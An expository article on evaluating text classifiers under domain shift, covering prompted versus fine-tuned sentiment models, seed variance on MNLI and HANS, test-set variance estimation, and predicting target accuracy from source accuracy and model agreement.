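Fine-tuned sentiment classifiers transfer much better to some kinds of text than to others. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026), RoBERTa trained on Amazon reviews had an F1 of 90.9 on IMDb, averaged over eight seeds, compared with 93.3 when trained on IMDb. On the tweets of Sent140, it had an F1 of 71.0 when trained on Amazon and 85.6 when trained on Sent140. If the score of a classifier trained on the target domain is a rough guide to what is achievable, a prompted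 model has little room to improve on the Amazon classifier for film reviews but much more for tweets. However, a prompted model can beat a classifier trained on the target domain.

### Label conventions and cost

When training and test data come from the same source, comparisons give mixed results. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) found that fine-tuned versions of BERTurk, a Turkish language model, beat every prompted model on online shopping reviews with three labels. Several prompted models were much closer when the only labels were positive and negative. With three labels, they tended to classify neutral reviews as positive or negative. By contrast, *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that most zero-shot models matched or beat a fine-tuned sentiment classifier. GPT-3.5-Turbo was one of two that consistently did worse.

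In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), Gemini-3.5-Flash with examples in its prompt scored a macro F1 of 64.2, higher than every fine-tuned classifier tested.

Some of these differences may come from the labels. A classifier trained on annotators' labels can learn where they drew the boundaries of a category such as "neutral", but a prompt that only names the category doesn't show this. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports an extreme example from a database of attacks. For the category "Unknown", three zero-shot models had F1 scores between 3 and 9, while two fine-tuned models scored 61 and 65. For bombings, a category with a more obvious meaning, Gemini 3 Flash essentially matched the fine-tuned models.

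The emotion datasets show the same pattern. On GoEmotions, which combines many positive feelings under "joy", GPT-6 Luna was 21.5 points behind the tabularisai model trained on that dataset. On BRIGHTER, a German dataset with only 1,388 training texts, it was 14.2 points ahead. Piccolo and colleagues can't separate the effect of labelling conventions from that of training-set size, because GoEmotions is also by far their largest dataset. On unfamiliar text, a convention learned from the source dataset may be wrong, as in BOSS, so fine-tuning can become a disadvantage.

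Cost can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) put the cost of sorting a million news articles by topic at $6 to $10 with fine-tuned classifiers and $276 to $1,272 with prompted models. On SST-2, the fine-tuned classifiers matched or exceeded the prompted models and were roughly 3 to 10 times faster.

### Test-set contamination

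A zero-shot model has no labelled training data to compare with a test text to judge whether the text is unfamiliar. Comparing the test with the model's pretraining text is usually impossible too, because the developer hasn't published it. If the test consists of appliance reviews, a large model may have learned from other appliance reviews, or even from the exact reviews in the test, which is called contamination.

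Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may have inflated the prompted models' scores on BOSS. They consider a shift in time the only certain domain shift for such models, so they recommend testing on data released after the pretraining text was collected. Neither their experiment nor the emotion study used such data.

The risk differs between datasets. Amazon displays a star rating next to each review, so ordinary web pages could contain both the text and the label. Workers assigned DynaSent's labels, so a model would normally have to see the published dataset or a copy of it to learn them. Seeing only the underlying Yelp reviews would make the wording familiar without revealing the labels. No published figure shows how much of gpt-3.5-turbo's 27-point lead on DynaSent came from such exposure.

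Contamination can also affect fine-tuned classifiers, since they too start from pretrained models. But smaller models often have better-documented training data. Piccolo and colleagues could exclude two datasets when testing XLM-EMO because its developers had listed its training sources. They had no similar list for GPT-6 Luna, so they could not rule out contamination.

### Variation with the prompt

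Rewording the prompt can change a prompted model's answers, much as a new random seed changes a fine-tuned classifier's. Piccolo and colleagues ran every prompted model with four versions of the question, each listing the emotions in a different order. The standard deviation of macro F1 across the versions, averaged over the ten datasets, was 1.3 points for GPT-6 Luna and 7.3 for Qwen3.5-2B. On one dataset of 163 comments, Qwen3.5-2B's scores on the best and worst versions of the question were 31 points apart.

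The smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, struggled partly because it favored whichever label came first. It chose that label 35.6% of the time, although the labels were rotated so that an unbiased model would choose it 25% of the time. On German, Spanish and French texts, it also scored 6.2 points higher when the instructions were in the language of the text instead of Italian, while GPT-6 Luna's score didn't change.

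GPT-6 Luna can also give different answers to an identical prompt. When Piccolo and colleagues repeated all four versions, 95.4% of its answers stayed the same. They estimated a standard deviation of 0.8 points from changing the prompt and 0.9 points from repeating it. The best and worst of three fine-tuning seeds differed by about 2 points on average, or a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 if the scores are normally distributed. For a strong prompted model, changing the prompt therefore shifted scores about as much as changing the seed did for fine-tuned models.

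Adding examples to the prompt means choosing how many to use and where to take them from. In the Llama-2 experiments, accuracy on SST-2 and Yelp varied more with the number of examples after fine-tuning than before. In BOSS, examples from Amazon raised gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on DynaSent by 2.7 points but lowered it on SemEval by 3.1.

A developer with no labelled text from the target distribution can't tell which prompt will work best on it. Reporting only the best of several prompts therefore overstates the accuracy to expect, just as reporting only the best training seed does for a fine-tuned classifier. It is fairer to compare the mean accuracy over several prompts, chosen without looking at the test labels, with the mean over several training runs.

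## One hundred classifiers trained on the same data

Two training runs can reach the same source accuracy and still differ widely on other text. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured this variation in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by fine-tuning BERT Base 100 times on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset that covers many genres of English. For each pair of sentences, the classifier predicts whether the first entails the second (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes through the same data. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

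On 9,815 held-out pairs from MNLI, the least accurate run scored 83.6% and the most accurate 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of pairs. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526. Some of those 526 have doubtful labels, while others require knowledge of the world, such as what nodding looks like.

### The word-overlap shortcut

McCoy and colleagues then tested the same runs on HANS, a challenge set designed to detect three shortcuts that classifiers tend to learn from MNLI. The simplest is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This often works, because a sentence that repeats part of another usually follows from it, but it fails when word order matters. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but does not entail it.

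A classifier that uses the second shortcut treats any unbroken sequence of words from the first sentence as implied by it, so it predicts that "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced". A classifier that uses the third does the same with any complete grammatical unit, such as the clause "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

For each shortcut, HANS has examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and examples where it gives the wrong answer. There are only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing scores 50%. A classifier that always follows the shortcuts scores 100% on the first kind of example and 0% on the second. The table covers only the second kind.

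| Examples where the shortcut fails | Lowest run (%) | Highest run (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap: subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Word overlap: phrase with a preposition | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Word overlap: relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Word overlap: conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Word overlap: passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
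| Word overlap: all five types | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Word sequence: all types | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Grammatical unit: all types | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

The classifiers performed almost identically on MNLI, but their accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. People find these sentences easy. Two researchers who each trained one classifier with identical code and data could have disagreed about whether BERT ignores word order completely or has learned a good deal about it.

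Even the better runs had not learned grammar in general, since every run failed almost completely on passives, wrongly inferring, for example, from "The senators were helped by the managers" that the senators helped the managers. Averages over several types of sentence can also hide variation between runs. Accuracy on the grammatical-unit examples ranged only from 3% to 24% across runs overall, but from 14% to 70% on those where the clause follows a word such as "unless".

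Some of the spread could come from how readily each run predicts "entailment". In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that runs with higher accuracy where a shortcut fails tend to have lower accuracy where it works. For word overlap, however, accuracy where the shortcut works stayed between 93% and 98%, so the better runs gained far more accuracy where it fails than they lost where it works.

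### Loss barriers between runs

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different sets of weights fit MNLI about equally well, so small chance differences in training determine which one a run reaches. Juneja and colleagues examined this idea using the 100 classifiers that McCoy's team had published, studying the intermediate weights between pairs of finished runs.

If w_A and w_B are the weights of two runs, interpolation gives a new classifier with weights

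w(α) = α w_A + (1 − α) w_B,

where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two runs. Juneja and colleagues tested the interpolated classifiers at steps of 0.1 on 512 MNLI pairs and measured their loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Loss is high when a classifier gives the correct label a low probability.

A loss barrier is a rise in loss between the two runs. Its height is the largest value, over all α, of

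L(w(α)) − [α L(w_A) + (1 − α) L(w_B)],

where L is the loss. In an invented example, two runs have losses of 0.40 and 0.44, and the classifier halfway between them has a loss of 0.60. The average of the two runs' losses is 0.42, so the barrier is at least 0.18 high. If there is no barrier, the two runs lie in the same basin, a region of weights in which the loss stays low along the straight lines between classifiers.

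This measure can miss a rise between two dips. If the loss along the line goes 0.40, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30, 0.40, the barrier height between the endpoints is zero, but the barrier height between the two low points is 0.10. Juneja and colleagues therefore also calculated the convexity gap, which is the greatest barrier height on any segment of the line.

They first compared the five most accurate and five least accurate runs on the HANS examples where the word-overlap shortcut fails. Interpolating between a good run and a bad one usually met a substantial barrier, but interpolating between two good runs or two bad ones did not. The barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs, even though they had chosen the runs by accuracy on HANS.

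Juneja and colleagues then sorted the runs into two clusters, using the convexity gaps between all pairs of runs. The smaller cluster contained 12 runs.

| Cluster | Mean accuracy on MNLI (%) | Mean accuracy on word overlap where the shortcut fails (%) | Standard deviation on word overlap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 84.4 | 30.1 | 11.0 |
| Smaller | 83.9 | 9.6 | 3.3 |

Runs in the smaller cluster behaved as if each sentence were an unordered collection of words. Runs in the larger cluster were more sensitive to sentence structure, which made them more likely to use the grammatical-unit shortcut, because that shortcut requires recognizing a clause. The smaller cluster therefore did better on examples designed to defeat the shortcut. A higher score on one part of a challenge set can thus reflect a different weakness rather than a better grasp of language.

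Cluster membership explains the worst runs better than it explains the overall spread. The standard deviation within the larger cluster was 11.0 points, almost as large as the 12 points for all 100 runs. With 88 runs in one cluster and 12 in the other, the published means and standard deviations imply that cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in word-overlap accuracy. A run's position between the two cluster centres predicts that accuracy better. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.65 when Juneja and colleagues used only 256 MNLI pairs, and was stronger with 512.

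The results also do not show that the barriers cause the differences in strategy. The distance between two runs' weights separated the clusters clearly too, and it predicted the runs' behaviour on HANS. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that distance could matter more, with barriers only keeping runs apart. They did rule out one simpler explanation, differences in how sharply the loss rises around each run, because this sharpness predicted word-overlap accuracy poorly.

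Evidence from other tasks and models is mixed. One hundred BERT classifiers trained to recognize duplicate questions again formed two clusters, but the clusters' mean F1 scores on a challenge set of reordered questions were only 1.2 points apart (43.6 and 42.4). Among 48 classifiers trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, one was separated from the rest and scored best on unfamiliar examples. RoBERTa classifiers trained on MNLI did much better than BERT on the word-overlap examples and formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as high.

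The two-stage method that GLUE-X also tested, which trains only the output layer before training the whole network, greatly reduced the barriers between BERT runs but changed accuracy on HANS only slightly. Reducing these barriers is therefore not enough to make runs transfer well.

### Test-set luck and true accuracy

When runs differ by a point or two, the cause may be the test set rather than the classifiers. Suppose two runs each have a true accuracy of 90%, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar reviews. On a test of 500 reviews, one may get 455 right and the other 447 because they make mistakes on different reviews. A second test set could reverse the order.

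Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to separate this luck from differences in true accuracy. Jordan first trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The most accurate run scored 1.4 points higher than the least accurate on 10,000 test images. Jordan then split the test images in half. The runs in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so choosing the best seed on one half barely improved accuracy on the other.

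Whether luck explains a spread between runs depends on whether the runs make their errors independently. In a hypothetical example, many runs label the same 400 reviews. Every run labels the same 384 correctly and has a 50% chance of mislabelling each of the other 16.

If the errors on the 16 reviews are independent, the number of errors has a variance of 16 × 0.25 = 4 and a standard deviation of 2, or 0.5 points of accuracy on 400 reviews. If instead all 16 reviews contain the same unusual construction, and each run classifies either all of them correctly or all of them incorrectly, the standard deviation is 8 errors, or 2 points. The average accuracy is 98% in both cases, and each review has the same chance of error, but only in the second case will the better runs also do better on new reviews.

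Jordan's estimator, Equation 3 in the paper, subtracts the variance expected from independent errors from the observed variance:

estimated true variance = n/(n − 1) × [V − (1/n²) × (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)].

Here n is the number of test examples and V is the variance of the error rate across runs. Test example i has variance vᵢ = eᵢ(1 − eᵢ), where eᵢ is the share of runs that get it wrong. In the invented example, vᵢ is 0.25 for each of the 16 difficult reviews and zero for the others. The second term is then 4/400², or 0.25 when accuracy is measured in percentage points. With independent errors, V is also 0.25, so the estimated true variance is zero. With shared errors, V is 4, and the estimate is 400/399 × (4 − 0.25) = 3.76, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

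Jordan applied the estimator to 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT Base and BERT Large on MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. MRPC has 3,668 training pairs and 1,725 test pairs.

| Model | Observed standard deviation (points) | Observed variance | Estimated true standard deviation (points) | Estimated true variance | Share of variance that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
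| BERT Base | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 7% |
| BERT Large | 2.24 | 5.02 | 2.08 | 4.33 | 86% |

Subtracting the true variance from the observed variance leaves 0.60 for BERT Base and 0.69 for BERT Large. Luck on the test set therefore affected both models similarly, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Unlike BERT Base, BERT Large also had runs that were really better or worse than others.

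This affects how much a developer gains by training many times and keeping the best run. For BERT Base, the 15% of runs that did best on the validation set (labelled data used for choosing between runs) were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. Choosing the best run can help with BERT Large, because some runs fail badly and test accuracy can differ by more than 15 points. It is better still to prevent these failures, and Jordan cites earlier advice to raise the learning rate gradually at the start, train for longer at a lower rate, and restore a correction that the original BERT code left out of its optimizer.

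Even with 1,000 runs, the estimate of the true variance for BERT Base is imprecise. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimated from 1,000 runs is about 4.5% of its value. For an observed variance of 0.64, the standard error is about 0.03, close to the estimated true variance of 0.04. With ten runs, it would be 0.30, so the estimator could detect large real differences but couldn't distinguish small ones from none.

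Such precision isn't needed on HANS. Each type of sentence has 1,000 examples, and vᵢ can't exceed 0.25, so independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points. The observed standard deviation for sentences with swapped subjects and objects is 17 points, so at least 99% of the variance reflects real differences between runs. On MNLI, a range of 1.2 points over 100 runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. Two runs disagree on 6.9% of pairs, so independent errors alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.19 points.

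For a task with two labels, we can calculate the variance due to luck directly from how often runs disagree. If a share q of runs label a review positive, the variance of their correctness on it is q(1 − q), whichever label is right. Two randomly chosen runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice that variance. The variance due to luck is therefore the average disagreement rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of reviews. With 1,000 reviews and 5% disagreement, the standard deviation due to luck is 0.5 points.

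Jordan gives a simpler formula that replaces disagreement with the error rate, so it needs only one run. It assumes that of the texts that 30% of runs label positive, 30% really are positive. The formula was very accurate on CIFAR-10, but it can overstate the effect of luck for fine-tuned language models, which start from the same weights and share many mistakes. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, five runs of RoBERTa Large misclassified an average of 4.3% of the film-review sentences in SST-2, but two runs disagreed on only 1.9%.

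### Pretraining seeds

McCoy and colleagues started all 100 runs from the BERT weights that Google had released, and they expected more variation if the pretraining seed also changed. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The MultiBERTs* by pretraining BERT Base 25 times, with new initial weights and a new data order each time. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task.

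| Test data | Agreement, same pretraining seed (%) | Agreement, different pretraining seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.1 | 95.6 |
| MNLI | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| HANS, where the shortcuts fail | 88.3 | 81.9 |

Changing the pretraining seed reduced agreement on all three, and most on HANS. Accuracy on these HANS examples varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. Fine-tuning a public model many times shows how that model behaves, but not how another model pretrained by the same recipe would. The comparisons between BERT and RoBERTa in earlier sections have this limitation, since each uses one pretrained version of each model.

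Separating the effect of pretraining from that of later training requires several runs of each. Sellam and colleagues did this for a measure of gender bias in systems that decide which person a pronoun refers to. They froze BERT's pretrained weights and, for each pretraining seed, trained a small classifier on BERT's output five times. The five-run averages had a standard deviation of 0.11 across pretraining seeds, compared with an expected 0.05 if the pretraining seed made no difference. They did no equivalent analysis for sentiment.

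Larger models do not necessarily vary less. The RoBERTa Large study used five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Its highest standard deviation was 18.2 points, on RTE, a small inference dataset where the mean accuracy was 69.6%. The paper calls this figure a variance, but its formula is for a standard deviation. These numbers would fit three runs near 84.5% and two near 47%, which is no better than guessing. RTE also appears in a second collection of tasks in the study, where its mean was 84.0%. The high standard deviation is therefore probably due to failed runs rather than a wide spread among successful ones.

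The study's figure for how often two MRPC runs were both correct can't be right either. The study reports an average of 52.3% of sentence pairs, as evidence that runs with similar accuracy can make different predictions. But the runs' average accuracy was 90.3%, and two classifiers that are each wrong on 9.7% of examples must both be right on at least 80.6%. Runs with equal accuracy can still make different errors, as they did on MNLI, but the MRPC figure is not evidence of this.

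### The spread on unfamiliar reviews

The HANS results show how much runs can differ on a challenge set, but not how much they differ when a developer moves a sentiment classifier from book reviews to appliance reviews. There appears to be no published experiment on the scale of McCoy's that trains a sentiment classifier dozens of times on one kind of review and tests each run on several others. The measures of spread in earlier sections mostly describe other situations. Dodge and colleagues measured source accuracy, the ELECTRA Base runs had DynaSent in their training data, and Piccolo and colleagues classified emotions in social media.

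*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* comes closer, with eight seeds for a RoBERTa classifier trained on Amazon reviews and tested on IMDb. Eight runs give a reasonable estimate of the mean but only a rough one of the spread, and they can easily miss an uncommon type of run.

On SST-2, two of the BERT Base classifiers with the same pretraining seed disagreed on 2.9% of sentences, so their accuracies could differ by at most 2.9 points on average. With the 872 sentences usually used for this test, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Dodge's team observed a smaller one, 0.28 points, with BERT Large, so there is little sign of real differences in accuracy on the source domain. Agreement could still be much lower on unfamiliar reviews, as it was on HANS.

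Jordan found that a change of domain does increase real variation, at least for images. After training a network 1,000 times on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Jordan estimated a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on held-out images. On ImageNet-V2, collected to resemble the original, it was 0.071. On three collections with a substantial shift, such as one of sketches, it was between 0.18 and 0.26, or five to eight times the ImageNet figure. These values are still much smaller than the 12 points on HANS's word-overlap examples. Unlike fine-tuned language models, Jordan's networks were also trained from scratch, which is an important difference.

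Accuracy should vary less between runs on reviews than on HANS. Jordan proves that the true variance equals the average covariance between errors on two randomly chosen examples, which measures how much a run that gets one wrong also tends to get the other wrong. HANS examples of the same type all have the same sentence structure, so a run that gets one wrong is likely to get many wrong. Reviews differ in length, vocabulary and construction, so a weakness in a run affects only some of them.

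Runs can differ moderately in accuracy on reviews and still differ greatly on one kind of sentence. Suppose 10% of appliance reviews depend on a construction on which the runs' accuracy varies as much as it does on swapped subjects and objects, with a standard deviation of 17 points. If the runs are equally accurate on the other 90%, their overall accuracy will have a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If only 1% of reviews depend on the construction, the standard deviation will be 0.17 points.

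This argument is weaker when one choice affects many texts. A large share of the examples in DynaSent and SemEval are neutral, and the Amazon training data give no clear rule for labeling text that expresses no opinion. If runs learn different rules by chance, each run's errors will be strongly correlated across these texts, and target accuracy could vary by several points between runs. BOSS does not report repeated runs of its main sentiment classifier, so this remains a guess.

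A researcher could find out with a fairly small experiment by fine-tuning one model 50 times on book reviews, testing every run on several other product categories, and applying Jordan's estimator. Review datasets are large, which would keep the effect of luck small. With 50,000 test reviews and 10% disagreement between runs, luck would contribute only 0.1 points to the standard deviation, so nearly all of any larger spread would be real.

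### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training method A gives a higher target accuracy than method B. If accuracy varies between runs with standard deviation s for both methods, the number of runs needed for each is approximately

m = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d² = 15.7 × s²/d²,

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the methods are equally good, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

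| Case | Standard deviation (points) | Difference to detect (points) | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented review target | 1.0 | 2 | 4 |
| Invented review target | 1.0 | 1 | 16 |
| Invented review target | 1.0 | 0.5 | 63 |
| BERT Base on MRPC | 0.80 | 1 | 11 |
| BERT Large on MRPC | 2.24 | 1 | 79 |
| BERT Base on HANS, word overlap | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| BERT Base on HANS, word overlap | 12 | 5 | 91 |

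The formula uses a normal approximation, so a researcher should add one or two runs when it gives fewer than about ten. Many of the differences discussed in earlier sections are under 1 point and come from one or a few runs. Such differences can't establish which method is better unless the spread on those targets is well below 1 point.

A larger test set can sometimes replace extra runs. For BERT Base on MRPC, nearly all the variation came from chance on the 1,725 test pairs. With an unlimited test set, the standard deviation would fall from 0.80 to 0.21 points, and by the same formula a single run per method would be nearly enough to detect a 1-point difference. For BERT Large, it would fall only to 2.08, and the researcher would still need 68 runs. It is therefore worth checking how much of the variation reflects real differences between the trained models before training more of them.

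More runs can't make up for a small test set either. If methods A and B differ in correctness on 6% of 1,000 reviews, the choice of reviews gives the difference in accuracy a standard error of about √(0.06/1,000), or 0.8 points, however many times the researcher trains each method. To account for both sources of uncertainty, Sellam and colleagues repeatedly resample both the seeds and the test examples with replacement and recalculate the difference each time. In one of their comparisons of gender bias, resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the examples gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so the result that had looked clear when only the seeds were resampled was not significant.

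Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. Sellam and colleagues doubled the length of pretraining for five of their models and compared each model with its earlier version. Mean accuracy on MNLI rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, and five pretraining seeds were enough to establish the gain (p < 0.001). Pairing works only when both methods can start from the same pretrained models and those models affect the two methods in similar ways.

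The formula also requires s, which is hard to estimate from a few runs. If three runs, a common number in published tables, have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is 0.5 to 6.3 points, which is too wide to be much use. For the same measured standard deviation, the interval narrows to 0.6 to 2.9 points with five runs and 0.8 to 1.5 with 20.

It takes more runs to find out how badly a run can turn out than to compare averages. In the MNLI experiment, 12 of the 100 runs belonged to the cluster that largely ignored word order. A researcher who trained five classifiers would have had about a 53% chance of missing that cluster, and would have needed 24 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one run from it. For a developer who will deploy only one run, each run's accuracy on labelled target text is more useful than a precise average.

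## Predicting transfer from source accuracy and from agreement between models

Source accuracy is the one result developers nearly always have before using a classifier on a new domain. To study how well it predicts target accuracy, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. For many pairs of domains, the points lay very close to a line.

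### The probit transform

The line is clearest after a change of scale called the probit transform. The probit of an accuracy is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, so the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. The fitted line is

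probit(target accuracy) = a × probit(source accuracy) + b,

where a is the slope and b is the intercept.

Suppose the slope is 0.9 and the intercept is −0.2. A source accuracy of 92% has a probit of 1.405. The predicted target probit is 0.9 × 1.405 − 0.2 = 1.065, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 85.6%.

Miller and colleagues measured the fit by calculating R-squared on the probits. It was at least 0.99 for models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on four other photograph collections, and 0.984 for models trained on satellite images and tested on images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of source data usually moved it along the line rather than off it.

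They also give a simple mathematical model in which such a line appears. Two labels are equally common, and each example is a list of d numbers. Examples with one label are normally distributed around a centre μ, and those with the other label around −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. For a linear classifier with weights θ,

probit(source accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖),

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. On the target, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

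probit(target accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(source accuracy) + βθ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖).

When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero. All linear classifiers then lie near one line with slope α/γ.

This argument requires that the classifier's weights don't depend on Δ. Pretraining can break this condition, because pretraining data may contain information about the target. The line can also disappear if the data vary more in some directions than in others and the shift changes that pattern. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 test images. R-squared was 0.44 when the noise was independent with equal variance in every pixel, and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the images.

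### Effective robustness

The line is a baseline for judging methods meant to improve transfer. Effective robustness is a classifier's target accuracy minus the accuracy the line predicts from its source accuracy. If a classifier scores 92% on the source and 88% on the target in the example above, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. A method that raises source accuracy to 94% and target accuracy to 88.5% improves transfer in the ordinary sense, but the resulting classifier has zero effective robustness because the line predicts 88.5% at that source accuracy.

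Effective robustness can mislead when reported alone. Miller and colleagues point out that a classifier can rise above the line if it sometimes answers at random. With two labels, suppose the classifier that scores 92% on the source and 85.6% on the target replaces half of its answers with coin tosses. Its accuracies fall to 71% and 67.8%. The line predicts 61.7% on the target, so its effective robustness is 6.1 points, although it is now less accurate on both domains. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both accuracies too.

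### Weak lines and equal source accuracies

Source and target accuracy were very weakly related on Camelyon17, a dataset for recognizing tumours in tissue slides, where the target slides come from a new hospital. Models with 95% source accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on the target. Much of this variation remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

On wildlife camera photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. R-squared was 0.881 for the pretrained models and 0.536 for the others. A developer would therefore need to know which line applies to a given classifier.

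In the BOSS experiments on text, plotting target performance against source performance gave straight lines, bent lines or V shapes, depending on the task. The fit can also depend on the direction of transfer. For the ten film-review classifiers from Hendrycks and colleagues whose accuracies appear earlier, the probit line has an R-squared of 0.94 when the classifiers are trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, but only 0.50 when they are trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2. The LSTM with word2vec scored 89.9% on IMDb, from which the fitted line predicts 80.6% on SST-2, but its actual accuracy was 63.7%. Ten classifiers are a small sample, but they show that a good fit in one direction does not guarantee one in the other.

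A line that predicts target accuracy from source accuracy can't rank classifiers with the same source accuracy, even if it fits almost perfectly, because it gives them all the same prediction. Suppose target accuracies in a varied collection of classifiers have a standard deviation of 10 points, and deviations from the line have a standard deviation of 1 point. R-squared is then 0.99, but the difference in target accuracy between two classifiers with equal source accuracy still has a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

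The 100 BERT runs on MNLI are the extreme case because they differed only in their seed. Their source accuracies were within 1.2 points of each other, so a line with a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.2 would put their target accuracies within about 1.4 points of each other. But their accuracies on sentences with subject and object swapped differed by up to 66 points.

### Agreement between classifiers

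Fitting the accuracy line requires labelled target text, because it uses the target accuracies of several classifiers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposes finding the line without target labels by using agreement, the share of examples on which two classifiers give the same label.

Each pair of classifiers has a source agreement and a target agreement. Baek and colleagues plotted one against the other on the probit scale and found three patterns across image datasets:

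- Where the accuracies lay close to a line, with an R-squared of at least 0.95, the agreements did too.
- Where both lines fitted well, they had almost the same slope and intercept.
- Where the accuracy line fitted poorly, with an R-squared of at most 0.75, the agreement line fitted poorly too.

The table shows five of their eight main comparisons. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer collections of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10.

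| Target data | Accuracy line: slope | Intercept | R-squared | Agreement line: slope | Intercept | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857 | −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839 | −0.226 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954 | −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.700 | −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411 | −0.094 | 0.424 |
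| Tissue slides | 0.373 | 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.226 |

The method doesn't require accuracy and agreement to be equal. Suppose two classifiers each have a source accuracy of 92% but agree on 95% of source examples because they share many errors. With a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.2, the line predicts a target accuracy of 85.6% and a target agreement of 90.0%. The method does require agreement to follow the same line as accuracy. If agreement stayed at 95% while accuracy fell, the agreement line would show no drop, and the method would wrongly predict a target accuracy of 92%.

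Baek and colleagues have no proof that the accuracy and agreement lines should match. In their experiments, the lines matched only for neural networks. Random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other methods lay on the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreement lines had different slopes or intercepts.

### ALine-S and ALine-D

Baek and colleagues turned these patterns into two estimators. ALine-S works in three steps:

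1. Calculate the source and target agreement of every pair of classifiers.
2. Fit a line to the probits of these agreements.
3. Apply that line to the probit of each classifier's source accuracy, and convert the result back to an accuracy.

The first step uses only unlabelled target text. The third uses labelled source text, which a developer normally has.

ALine-D also uses how much each pair agrees on the target. For classifiers i and j, it sets

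(tᵢ + tⱼ)/2 = Tᵢⱼ + a × [(sᵢ + sⱼ)/2 − Sᵢⱼ],

where s and t are the probits of source and target accuracy, and S and T are the probits of source and target agreement. The slope a comes from the agreement line. Only tᵢ and tⱼ are unknown. Each pair supplies one such equation, and ALine-D finds the values of t that best satisfy all of them. It needs at least three classifiers, because two supply only one equation for two unknowns.

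In an invented example, classifiers A, B and C have source accuracies of 92%, 90% and 88%.

| Pair | Source agreement (%) | Target agreement (%) | Target agreement predicted by the line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 93 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| A and C | 91 | 85.6 | 84.3 |
| B and C | 90 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

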